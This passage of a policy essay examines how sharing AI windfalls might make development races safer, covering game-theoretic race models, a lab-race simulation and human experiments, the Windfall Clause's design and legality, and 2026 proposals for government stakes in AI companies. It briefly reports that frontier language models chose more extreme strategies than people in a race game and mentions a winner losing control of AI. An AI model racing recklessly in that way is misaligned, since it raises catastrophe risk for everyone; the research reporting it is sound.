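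It also matters who receives the shared gains. If half the prize went to causes that neither side cared about, and nothing went to the follower, the region would widen, running from 40 to 240. Under an equal split, each side would prefer the other to pay for deployment, so both might wait even when the AI was safe and valuable. Tan accepts this on the grounds that the world can make up for a delay but not for a catastrophe.

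This result depends on the assumption that somebody will deploy. D cancels out because a side that holds back still suffers if its rival's AI fails. If holding back meant that nobody deployed, each side would compare deploying with a payoff of zero, so D would not cancel out. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that does not strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war is a stronger reason for restraint. Guaranteed shares are therefore most useful when each rival is convinced that the other will deploy.

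Tan recommends combining shares of the gains with a large deposit that a developer would forfeit if it deployed a system without independent safety certification. Mutual inspection would also help, because a leader that could see its rival was years behind could take its time. But inspection might also prompt a developer that saw it was about to lose to rush out an unsafe system, and a guaranteed share would give it less reason to do so.

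### Giving the laggard yesterday's discoveries

Competitors could also share knowledge before anyone wins. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a Centre for the Governance of AI draft named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a deal in which the laggard gives up its own attempt to build transformative AI. In return, the leader hands over an old discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, both go back to racing.

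The leader can pursue the prize without competition from the laggard. The laggard gets useful technology that the leader has already tested, so it avoids paying for the research and repeating the leader's mistakes. Both sides also benefit from having fewer accidents, because in this model an accident by one harms the other too.

Paying the laggard to stay out often fails. The leader would keep advancing until the laggard was too far behind to be a threat, and would then have no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal. If the leader shares its discoveries instead, the laggard stays close enough to re-enter the race, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its word. Payments do work in some versions of the model, particularly if discoveries come slowly.

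Stafford and Trager find a "Goldilocks" effect when the prize is very large and smaller advances are moderately valuable. The leader and the laggard reach a deal only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. In one example, a laggard one discovery behind would rather race and a leader three or more ahead would rather stop sharing, so they reach a deal only when the gap is two.

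Better information can also make this race safer, unlike in the earlier model, because the rivals meet repeatedly and each can detect and punish cheating. Some deals survive even if one side cannot observe the other at all, but fewer do.

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The first American and Soviet drafts offered no such exchange. Countries that could have built a bomb within a few years objected, and by June 1968 the text included a duty to share peaceful nuclear technology. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about forty could build them. Security guarantees from allies explain part of this gap, and some studies have found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek a bomb.

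This kind of bargain may not combine well with a promise to share the final prize. In the Goldilocks example, a laggard that loses the race is 4 units worse off in every later period. When Stafford and Trager reduce this loss to 1 unit, the leader has less to fear from a race and won't share its discoveries whatever the gap between the two sides, so they race. A guaranteed share for the loser would reduce the same loss.

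### If the chief executive directs the money

The case for the Windfall Clause assumes that the winner and loser of the race value the donations equally. Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the winner would value them more if he chose where they went. A founder who owns 10% of a company can normally spend that share of its profits as he likes. If the company has promised half its profits to good causes and he chooses the causes, he has 5% to spend on himself and controls how another 50% is donated. He could not buy a yacht with the 50%, but he could use it to promote his political views, which many very rich people care about more.

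A rival chief executive would find this worse than an ordinary defeat, because a personal or ideological opponent might have trillions of dollars to spend on his own projects. Without the clause, the profits would have gone to a broad group of shareholders, probably including the rival through an index fund.

To see how much this might matter in the race model, suppose enmity is 0.5 and the companies have pledged half the prize. The winner values its donations as much as its own money, while the loser considers them 90% as bad as a disaster. A safe win is still worth 1 to the winner, but its value to the loser falls from 0.5 to 0.3, which raises effective enmity to 0.7. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 71%.

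Larks suggests naming the same beneficiaries for every company in advance, for example by paying everyone in the world an equal amount in cash. One commenter replied that O'Keefe and colleagues had already proposed paying the money into a trust outside the company's control. Larks answered that no company appeared to have set up a binding trust, and that managers would probably have a lot of influence over its design. Board oversight would help little, because many technology companies have weak boards or founders with extra votes. Larks's objection is a good reason to settle the recipients before the race ends, and it is much weaker against a clause that does so.

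### Motives that money does not reach

Bova and colleagues assume that the prize can be divided and that one part of it can substitute for another, but states may want something for which neither is true. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the argument that the United States must build superintelligent AI before its adversaries do. The argument assumes that such an AI would give its owner a decisive military advantage, probably by making other countries' nuclear deterrents useless, and that states care above all about survival. If so, a rival's promise of a tenth of the profits would not make a state feel safe. It would need a share of the military power, or some other protection that it could still rely on after losing the race.

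Katzke and Futerman think each state would prefer mutual restraint to a race, because a state that saw its rival approaching such an advantage might attack the rival's data centres, and whichever state won could lose control of the AI. They think a state would race only if it expected others to. If they are right, states need ways to check on each other more than they need compensation for losing.

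Some competitors race because they believe they are the safest. Tan cites statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as examples of this reasoning. In Tan's model, a side that thinks its own AI is more likely to be safe than its rival's has an extra motive to go first, equal to D times the difference between the two probabilities. With the earlier numbers, if each side gives its own AI a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's 40%, this motive is worth 10, exactly the cost of deployment. Each would then want to go first even if the AI were almost worthless. An equal split would not stop them, because sharing the money does not persuade a company that its competitor is careful.

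### Rewards for staying in the race

A share that goes only to competitors also gives others a reason to join the race. In the table above, halving the enmity between two teams from 1 to 0.5 when capabilities are public reduces the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%. If the promise of a share attracts three more teams, the chance rises back to 67%.

Stafford and Trager's bargain creates a similar incentive, since a laggard must stay close enough to threaten the leader to keep receiving discoveries. The countries with the most influence on the Non-Proliferation Treaty's terms included several that could have built a bomb. An agreement can reduce this incentive by fixing its membership at the start, or by paying people whether or not their country or company takes part.

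### How much of the danger comes from the prize

Sharing can make a race safer under the models' assumptions, but the models cannot be used to measure how much of the pressure on real companies comes from the prize. Gan (2026) tries to estimate this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* by simulating three AI laboratories, each of which decides how much of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. The simulation covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field.

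The racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that set the best pace for all three, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4%. Gan attributes the difference to two causes, the contest for commercial leadership and the fact that each laboratory bears only part of the danger it creates. Removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap, leaving the chance of catastrophe at roughly 11% or less. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap. The contest accounts for less of the gap if the other cause is removed first. Averaged over the two orders, its share is 65% in the first case and 44% in the second.

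These percentages are uncertain because the 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan did not measure how strongly real laboratories want to win. Instead, Gan's simulation assumes that they spend half their computing power on research and calculates what could make that rational. Impatience and the unequal burden of risk explain less than a tenth of the pressure to race, so Gan attributes the rest to the contest. If laboratories are instead racing because they underestimate the danger, sharing the prize would slow them much less.

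Gan also finds that restraint by one laboratory achieves far less than a rule that binds every laboratory. If every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, all of them would slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but does not limit the speed of development, and in the simulation it does not slow the race.

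None of these models is an experiment, and most assume that competitors calculate their own interests accurately. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), real people played a race in pairs. In each round they chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. A player who finished first or tied then risked a setback that could wipe out all their earnings, and the risk grew with the share of their choices that had been unsafe. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

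Players in every group often chose the unsafe option, and raising the maximum from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. Their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either, but they were much more likely to take risks if their opponent had just done so. Falling behind also seemed to encourage risk, though this result was statistically fragile. The researchers had not planned these last two analyses in advance.

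The findings fit the idea that competitive pressure makes people careless, but not the assumption that they weigh the danger precisely. A player who copies an opponent's recklessness might do so no matter what the loser receives. But Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier contest experiments in which people often took greater risks when prizes were closer to winner-take-all.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that frontier language models used more extreme strategies than people did in the same game. In both studies the player in front won a prize of 100, far more than the 0.6 to 2.4 paid in a single round, and the players split the prize only if they tied. Guaranteeing the loser 10, 25 or 50 of the 100 would test the argument for sharing directly, but neither study did this.

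## A company can bind itself now: the Windfall Clause

A company can promise away part of its future profits with only its board's agreement, whereas a deal between the United States and China needs both governments and might take decades to negotiate. Bostrom sketched such a promise in 2014, covering only profits above a trillion dollars. For several years nobody turned the sketch into a contract, largely because giving away a fortune looks like a breach of directors' duty to act in their company's interests.

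In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020), O'Keefe recalls that researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute liked the idea but for this reason had done nothing with it. He took up the legal question as an intern there in summer 2018 and decided it was not "a particularly hard case". The full design came out in 2020.

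### From profits to a payment

O'Keefe and colleagues define a company's annual profits as the whole corporate group's income before income taxes. The parties divide these profits by gross world product for the same year, using estimates from a body they have agreed on, such as the World Bank. The result determines what the company owes, under a schedule that works like income tax bands.

| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share of the profits in this band that the company gives away |
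|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Gross world product is now roughly $120 trillion a year, so the rate changes at profits of $120 billion, $1.2 trillion and $12 trillion. A company that earned $2.4 trillion would owe nothing on the first $120 billion, 1% of the next $1,080 billion and 20% of the last $1,200 billion, or $250.8 billion in all. The next table compares this with the amounts owed on a smaller and a larger profit, and under Bostrom's trillion-dollar ceiling.

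| Annual profit | Share of gross world product | Owed under the 2020 schedule | Part of the company's profit | Owed above a $1 trillion ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600 billion | 0.5% | $4.8 billion | 0.8% | Nothing |
| $2.4 trillion | 2% | $250.8 billion | 10.5% | $1.4 trillion |
| $18 trillion | 15% | $5.17 trillion | 28.7% | $17 trillion |

The 2020 schedule is much gentler because a company that had reached Bostrom's ceiling would gain nothing by earning more. O'Keefe and his co-authors wanted a signatory to keep part of every extra dollar, so that it would have no reason to hold its profits down. This makes the payment smaller. Divided equally among the world's 8.2 billion people, $250.8 billion comes to about $30 each.

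The 1% band raises little money, and its rate is roughly what a typical Fortune 500 company already gives to charity. Its purpose is to give companies and recipients practice. A company that has paid small sums for some years will find it harder to argue later that it never meant the promise to bind it, and the recipients will have had time to set themselves up. In 2018 only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, earned enough to reach this band, which starts at profits of 0.1% of gross world product. Apple earned about 0.06% that year but has since passed 0.1%. The Future of Life Institute estimates that even the most profitable company is still several hundred billion dollars short of 1% of gross world product.

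Because the schedule applies to each company separately, it raises much less from an industry with several winners. Suppose ten AI companies each earned 0.9% of gross world product, or $1.08 trillion. Each would owe $9.6 billion, so together they would give away $96 billion out of $10.8 trillion. One company with the same total profit would owe about $1.93 trillion, twenty times as much. The clause suits a world in which one or two companies take nearly everything, which is the outcome its designers worried about. It would raise little from a boom whose profits were spread among model developers, chip makers and cloud providers.

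The rates and bands are only an illustration. The report suggests several other bases for the calculation, including a company's market value and a cap on what each share can pay out. OpenAI's former structure had such a cap, which limited first-round investors to a hundred times their money.

### Who receives it, and under what kind of promise

The company would pay a separate body, which O'Keefe and colleagues call a distributor. They sketch three possible designs. In one, a panel of experts funds whichever projects most improve people's lives. In another, every living person is an equal beneficiary of a single trust. In the third, an oversight board pays teams to apply AI to problems such as disease and poor infrastructure.

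A trust for everyone is the easiest to explain and probably the hardest for a chief executive to use for his own purposes. But it might do less good per dollar. The charity evaluator GiveWell has found several health programmes, including malaria prevention, more cost-effective than handing out cash. A panel of experts could choose such programmes, but governments would be tempted to fight over the money it controlled. The report's safeguards include barring managers from approving grants that mainly benefit their own country, capping what any one country can receive, and giving an outside party a contractual right to sue the managers. Usually only state attorneys general can sue a charity's managers for misusing its money, and they have little incentive to.

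The promise is a contract between the company and the distributor. Courts often won't enforce a bare promise of a gift, so the distributor would promise something in return, such as setting up programmes and publicising the company's part in them, which makes the agreement an ordinary bargain. Even without an exchange, American courts have long favoured charities that sue over broken promises, although California and New York require the charity or someone else to have acted on the promise first.

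Even if the clause is enforceable, a court would still have to choose a remedy. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the windfall clause has a remedies problem*, argues that no satisfactory remedy exists if the company breaks its contract. American law gives some support to this worry. When a court enforces a promise because someone relied on it, rather than because it was part of an exchange, it may limit the remedy "as justice requires". A judge asked to order payment of a quarter of a trillion dollars a year might well award less. This is another reason to write the clause as an exchange.

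### Why a board may sign

The legal argument focuses on Delaware law because more large American companies incorporate in Delaware than in any other state. Delaware companies may give to charity, and courts review their gifts under the business judgment rule, deferring to directors who decided carefully and had no personal stake. The benefit to the company can be intangible, such as goodwill.

Delaware courts also require a gift to be reasonable in size. As a guide, they use the federal tax code, which lets a company deduct gifts of up to 10% of its taxable income. In the only Delaware case on this requirement, about gifts to a museum, the parties disagreed about whether the company was giving 7% of its net income or between 15% and 17%. The court found the amount reasonable without deciding which figure was right.

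A company with profits of $18 trillion would owe almost 29% of them, well beyond anything a court has approved. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the directors made it. They compare the promise to stock options. In 2005, soon after investors had valued Facebook at $100 million, the company granted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options that later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. The award looks absurd in hindsight, but the options were worth little when Facebook granted them.

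*The Windfall Clause* also estimates the expected cost to a company of signing a clause. Suppose a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. Under the schedule, it would then owe $488 billion a year, based on a forecast of gross world product for 2060. After discounting at 10% a year for the delay and adjusting for the 99% chance of never paying, the expected cost is $649 million. The largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave $414 million in the same prices.

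The calculation slightly understates the clause's cost. It multiplies each payment by 0.9 for every year of delay, but discounting at 10% usually means dividing by 1.1, which gives about $1.08 billion. However, this is the cost of the promise for all time, while Gilead's figure is for a single year. A large technology company could afford either amount.

To rely on this defence, directors would need to show that they had considered the likely cost and benefits and had reason to think the promise was good for the company, and that none of them stood to gain from the recipient. A court would probably not defer to a manager who also had a job at the charity.

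The promise also becomes harder to challenge over time. A shareholder normally has three years to sue over a breach of directors' duties. In a dispute over a ten-year ship charter signed in 1986, a Delaware court held that this period began at signing and did not restart with each payment. A shareholder who objected to the clause only when its payments became enormous would probably be too late. A court would also hesitate to cancel the payments, because the distributor would by then be an innocent party with a contractual right to the money.

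Some doubt remains, mostly because nobody has tried this. A single case about a museum is thin support for a promise worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and *The Windfall Clause* acknowledges that judges might depart from precedent for such a novel contract. It also raises the possibility that directors could lawfully sign the clause but breach their duty by honouring it. According to the paper, a court would probably reject this argument, since directors often make bargains that turn out badly and still have to keep them. The biggest limitation is that the defence depends on a windfall being unlikely when the board signs, so it gets weaker as a windfall becomes more likely.

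Directors' duties matter less for some AI companies now than they did in 2020. Lévesque (2026) explains in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, which combine profit with a social purpose. Google's parent, Alphabet, is still an ordinary corporation, and the legal argument is mainly useful to companies like it. But Lévesque also concludes that all three, whatever their structure, settle conflicts between mission and money in favour of money, so a board that is free to sign the clause may still not want to.

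The law is less clear outside the United States. A related post, *England & Wales & Windfalls*, finds that signing would not breach directors' duties in English law either, though several differences from Delaware law could make the clause harder to enforce. China's company law requires companies to "bear social responsibilities", but nobody can enforce that provision, and the 2020 report disclaims any expertise in Chinese law.

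### Why a company might want to

A board would still need a reason to agree to a clause. The report suggests that one could win over customers, help the company recruit and keep staff, and make governments less inclined to tax the company heavily or seize it. Promising to share with the whole world might be especially useful abroad, because a government that took over the company's local business would annoy every other country expecting a payment.

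O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than companies with a poor one. AI companies compete fiercely for researchers, so a discount that large seems unlikely to carry over to them, but a much smaller one might be enough. A 1% discount would save a company with a $5 billion annual payroll $50 million a year, which over time would cover much of the $649 million in the example.

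The report also gives the example of Union Minière, a Belgian company that mined uranium in the Congo and made enormous profits from the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor refused because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits. Union Minière made its offer when the profits had already come in and become embarrassing, whereas a company that signed a Windfall Clause would gain goodwill from the start and pay decades later, if ever.

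These two advantages conflict, because a promise earns goodwill if people think it costs the company something, while the legal argument is that it costs the company very little. The report describes signing as a costly signal of good intentions, but a board that expects never to pay can send that signal almost for free. Customers and employees may realize this. Directors who expected a windfall would also find the clause more expensive, so signing is, if anything, mild evidence that the company does not expect one.

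The hope of avoiding taxes has a similar difficulty. *The Windfall Clause* says that a clause might make governments less likely to tax a windfall, but also that it isn't intended to replace taxation. A company could therefore sign, still be taxed on its windfall, and pay twice. The paper suggests that an independent body could release a signatory from some of its payments if a well-designed global tax came into force, but not for a poorly designed national tax.

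### Moving the profits, or never making them

With trillions of dollars at stake, a company would have a strong motive to look for loopholes. Booking the profits in an offshore subsidiary would not help, because the clause, unlike many taxes, could apply to profits the group earned anywhere in the world. A company that moved profits anyway might be committing fraud or breaching its duty to perform the contract in good faith, though an English court may not read such a duty into the contract.

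Paying everything out to shareholders before the money is due would not work either, at least if the clause is binding. The clause would create a debt, and Delaware companies can pay dividends only from what is left after counting their debts.

A signatory could also sell its AI to a company that had not signed, but O'Keefe and colleagues think this would rarely be worthwhile. Suppose an AI system will earn $3 trillion, of which the clause would leave shareholders $1 trillion. The sale price would also count as profit under the clause, so if the company sold the system for less than $3 trillion, shareholders would get less than $1 trillion.

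This is persuasive for a system that is already making a fortune, but much less so for an early sale. Consider a project with a one-in-twenty chance of earning $10 trillion in a single year and otherwise nothing. A buyer who didn't mind the risk would pay up to $500 billion for it, and the company would owe $3.8 billion of that under the clause. If the company kept the project, it would have a one-in-twenty chance of owing $1.77 trillion, or $88.5 billion on average. Selling early to an outsider would therefore save it about $85 billion on average. A drafter could close this gap by requiring anyone who bought the company's AI to take on the clause as well.

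A company that grows without declaring profits is harder to deal with, because it can spend everything it earns on data centres, become very valuable and owe nothing. Anthropic, for example, made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to the filing that Lévesque cites, in a year when investors valued it at close to $1 trillion. Reinvestment is usually what a growing company should do, and the 2020 report opposes punishing it. A trigger based on market value would be harder to avoid, because shareholders would object to attempts to push the share price down, but it could require a company to pay when it had no profits to pay with.

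### Value that never becomes profit

Some of the gains from advanced AI would not appear in anyone's accounts. If a company sold its AI cheaply, customers would receive most of the value and the company would owe little under the clause. Low prices are a form of sharing, and perhaps a good one, but they don't help people who can't afford the product or who have lost their jobs to it.

A greater worry is that the company could take its gains as power. A founder could reserve the best systems for the company's own use, to influence elections or make governments dependent on the company, without earning any profit that the clause would count. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that they largely avoid the question of who should control advanced AI. Their clause would leave the company's owners in charge, and even the version that pays in shares would use non-voting shares. They argue that giving away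 part of its wealth would leave a company with slightly less power. With a payment of 10% of profits, the effect would be very slight.

### Later boards and rivals who have not signed

A new board can quickly reverse a company policy, but it could not change a Windfall Clause without the consent of the distributor, the other party to the contract. The distributor might still agree to easier terms if a government pressured it or if the company had friends on the distributor's board. One of the report's precautions is to set up several trusts in different countries, with a rule that cuts off any trust that falls under improper control and sends its money elsewhere.

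A company that signs alone has to compete for investment with companies that haven't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues take this problem seriously because it would favour less public-spirited companies in a race. They suggest paying the distributor in shares, while letting the company raise money by selling new shares with a prior claim on windfall profits.

This probably can't solve the problem. Investors pay for a share of a company's future profits, and if the clause will take part of those profits, someone has to bear the loss. Exempting new investors would make it easier to raise money but would weaken the promise. If a start-up signed with 100 shares and later issued 900 exempt ones to investors and staff, the clause would apply to only a tenth of its profits. The disadvantage of signing would disappear under Bova and colleagues' all-or-nothing version of the clause.

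Even if every company signed, the clause could discourage some useful investment. A project that returned 20% a year before tax would return 15% after a 25% tax on profits. If the company could not deduct its clause payments from taxable income, the return would fall to 11% in the clause's 20% band and 5% in the 50% band. Many companies would drop a risky project at 5%. The report mainly answers that such profits are too unlikely to affect decisions today. That is a good answer until a company earns a windfall, but a poor one afterwards. The report also argues that some lost innovation may be acceptable when a company's gains are already enormous and the public bears many of the risks.

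### No signatures so far

No AI company has publicly signed a Windfall Clause as of early December 2026, more than six years after the report. The law is probably not the main obstacle, since two of the leading companies have a legal form that makes giving away profits easier to defend. Companies may have expected too little benefit from signing. Nobody has offered boards a finished contract, either. O'Keefe and his co-authors left the final schedule and the choice of recipient to later work, and wrote that they were not very confident that companies should adopt the clause.

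Companies have made other promises instead. Anthropic said in October that it would commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund if its stockholders approved (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*). The commitment would take effect without a windfall, so in ordinary times it is more generous than the clause. At profits of $2.4 trillion, however, 5% of the shares would carry a claim on less than half of what the clause would collect. The fund would also be an entity within Anthropic, whereas the clause depends on an outside distributor that can take the company to court. Anthropic's founders have made a separate giving pledge, which the headline of Canelakes (2026) describes as *"Voluntary, revocable"*.

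## The public share should be taken by law

A legislature could require every leading AI company to give the same fraction of its shares to a public wealth fund. The public would then own part of whichever company won, even if its board would never have signed a Windfall Clause.

Suppose four companies are each worth $1 trillion, and each has the same chance of winning a race that will leave the winner worth $4 trillion and the other three worthless. A fund with 5% of each company has $200 billion of shares today and will still have $200 billion after the race, whichever company wins. If the fund had instead put its $200 billion into one company, it would own 20% of that company and have a one-in-four chance of $800 billion and a three-in-four chance of nothing. A government that expects to need the money for people who lose their jobs to AI should prefer the certain amount. If three of the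 companies had promised 5% voluntarily and the fourth had refused, the public would have a one-in-four chance of getting nothing.

The fund could still end up with less than 5% of the winner. If the winner doubled its number of shares to raise money and pay its staff, the fund's 5% would become 2.5%. If the winner were a fifth company, founded after the transfer, the fund would own none of it. A law can deal with both problems by requiring companies to top up the fund's share when they issue new shares and by covering new companies.

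### The 2026 proposals

In April OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in a policy paper. According to the passage quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, the fund could invest in AI companies and the many firms that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left policymakers and AI companies to work out where the fund's first assets would come from. It called its ideas "early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

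By July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed giving the government 5% of the company, the Financial Times reported. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* adds that he wanted every leading American AI developer to give the same share to a fund like Alaska's Permanent Fund, which pays the state's residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. A source in Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) called the talks "very preliminary".

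Speaking of voluntary stakes, President Trump had already told reporters in June that a government stake in AI companies "almost becomes a partnership with the American public", as Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported. According to *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026), his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts a 2025 law created for children, while his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, preferred a wealth fund. Neither OpenAI nor the administration had settled who would vote the shares.

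Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal is much larger and is compulsory. Under the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which he introduced in the U.S. Senate in June, a company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI would owe a one-time tax in new shares, enough to give the Treasury half of the company's equity. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, so each old share would represent half as much of the company. The tax would apply to companies in data centres, AI chips and advanced robotics as well as to developers of large models. A company with both AI and other businesses would have 90 days to separate them.

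The bill would close both gaps in the four-company example. Any company that later issued more shares would owe the fund an equal number, and a newcomer would owe the tax once its AI receipts passed the threshold.

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the shares. The president would appoint its members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, with the Senate's consent, and no more than four could belong to the same party. The commission would also choose company directors, who could put goals such as public safety and worker welfare ahead of the company's financial interests. With exactly half the votes, it could block any proposal that needed a majority but could not pass one alone. Founders with special voting shares would lose much of their control because the company would have to issue new shares of every class, so a founder with 60% of the votes would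 end up with 30%.

The bill would authorise yearly payments of 5% of the fund's value, for cash payments to Americans and for public needs such as health care and housing. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sanders's Senate office, estimates that these payments would initially be worth more than $1,000 a year per person. We can apply the same arithmetic, with a population of about 340 million, to the smaller stakes.

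| Public stake | Value now | Yearly payment per American at 5% of value |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $6 |
| 5% of every company in Sanders's estimate | $700 billion | $103 |
| 50% of every company in Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $1,029 |

A blog post, *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, argues that a 5% fund is either based on hype or far too small to cover the damage AI will do. The table shows how little it would pay at today's valuations. If the companies became ten times as valuable, a 5% stake in all of them would pay about $1,000 a year, which is as much as Sanders's fund would pay at the start but still not enough to replace a lost salary.

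It is less clear where the cash would come from in the meantime. The fund could not sell its shares, and Sanders expects the payments to come from dividends, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Every share receives the same dividend, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion. Many of the companies make no profit, as Sanders acknowledged. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Mueller that he expected no dividends "in any normal sense for a very long time". If he is right, the fund would have very little money during that time, despite its many votes.

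### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which improves the chances of some public stake but probably not of Sanders's version. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, reports that Sanders will chair the Senate's health, education, labor and pensions committee and plans to reintroduce a different bill in January that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Gioino reports no plan to reintroduce the fund bill, which will lapse with the old Congress. A new version would normally go to the Finance Committee, because it is a tax, and would then need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

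A voluntary deal would probably also need Congress to act. The government acquired its 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel under the CHIPS Act, which subsidises chip factories, but Axios notes that no similar law covers AI developers. OpenAI and the White House do not appear to have announced an agreement since July. Executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the idea in June, and some Republican senators were sceptical. *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (Mueller, 2026) reports that progressive Democrats, with the 2028 election in mind, are considering how they would use government stakes in companies for their own goals.

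### A regulator that owns shares

A government that owns part of an AI company loses money when it restricts that company. If it owned a stake in OpenAI, it would have a financial interest in every decision about whether to hold back one of OpenAI's models. How much this matters depends on the size of the stake. If a new safety rule cut valuations by 10%, a 5% stake in OpenAI would lose about $4 billion, which is tiny next to the federal budget. Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion, and voters' payments would fall by a tenth.

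This conflict of interest isn't entirely new. The federal government already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax and regulates the companies that pay it. But tax revenue comes from the whole economy, whereas a fund that held only AI shares would depend on one industry. Norway's fund is safer in this respect because it has well over $2 trillion spread across thousands of companies around the world (Zuckerman 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). OpenAI's broad fund would have the same advantage. But a broad fund would gain much less if one AI company took everything, which is the case the public most needs to insure against.

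Investors seem to expect governments to protect companies in which they hold stakes. Fortune (2026) reports that government stakes lifted the share prices of many companies, and that Intel's shares rose more than 300% in the year after the first report of a possible stake. A broad rally in chip shares explains part of Intel's rise. But if a stake makes a company look safer to investors, it could give today's leading companies an advantage over newcomers. Zuckerman worries that an AI fund would protect the companies from regulation and competition.

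Sanders wants the government to own shares so that it can restrain the companies. His commission could stop reckless company decisions that no regulator had the power to stop. But the bill would forbid the commission to vote in ways that coordinated competitors. Although it would own half of every leading laboratory, it apparently could not vote for all of them to slow down together. In Gan's simulation, slowing one laboratory achieved far less than a common rule, so this restriction would remove much of the safety benefit of owning shares in all of them. Congress could add an exception for safety.

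Control of the government's stakes would also pass from one administration to the next. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposes government stakes partly because of what Democrats might do with them, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). Democrats have the same reason to worry about Trump. A fund whose shares had no voting rights would avoid this problem, but the public would then have no say in what the companies did.

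### People outside the United States

Sanders's bill justifies the tax by arguing that AI derives its value from "humanity's collective intelligence" and must benefit humanity. Yet its payments would go only to Americans, who make up about 4% of humanity. A Kenyan programmer whose code helped to train a model would get nothing. If Congress shared the same $350 billion equally among everyone alive, each person would receive about $43 a year, but Congress seems very unlikely to vote for that.

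Other governments could buy shares once the companies are listed, or tax AI sales in their own countries. Rich countries can do both, but poor ones have little money for shares and small markets to tax. A promise like the Windfall Clause, in which a company can name all of humanity as the beneficiary, would do more for poor countries if the company kept it.

A national fund also does not insure Americans against a foreign winner. If a Chinese company captured all the gains, shares in four American companies would be worthless. The fund therefore cannot replace the deal between great powers that Forethought describes.

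### Challenges in court

Companies would almost certainly sue over a compulsory transfer of shares. The Fifth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. In 2015 the Supreme Court applied this rule to a programme that made raisin growers hand over part of their crop. A company could argue that the rule covers shares too.

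Sanders answers by calling the transfer an excise tax on AI activity, since Congress has broad powers to tax and courts seldom treat a tax as a taking. The shares would also be newly issued, so no shareholder would have to surrender any. But a federal tax that a company can pay only in voting stock has little precedent, and the outcome in court would be uncertain. Sacks called the plan a "stupidity tax" and warned of nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*).

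The government could avoid the constitutional problem by paying for the shares, as it did when it gave Intel grants in return for a stake in the company. But at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, 5% of that company alone would cost $42.6 billion. The Trump administration had put less than that, roughly $26.7 billion, into 30 such deals by July, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*.

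### Gifts and favours

A donated stake avoids the lawsuit, but a company that gives shares to the government that regulates it may expect something back. News of OpenAI's offer came days after Washington delayed the release of the company's GPT-5.6 model. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked more like a "political move" than a way to benefit the public. *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (Nolan, 2026) points out that a small gift made before a company goes public also costs relatively little and earns a lot of goodwill.

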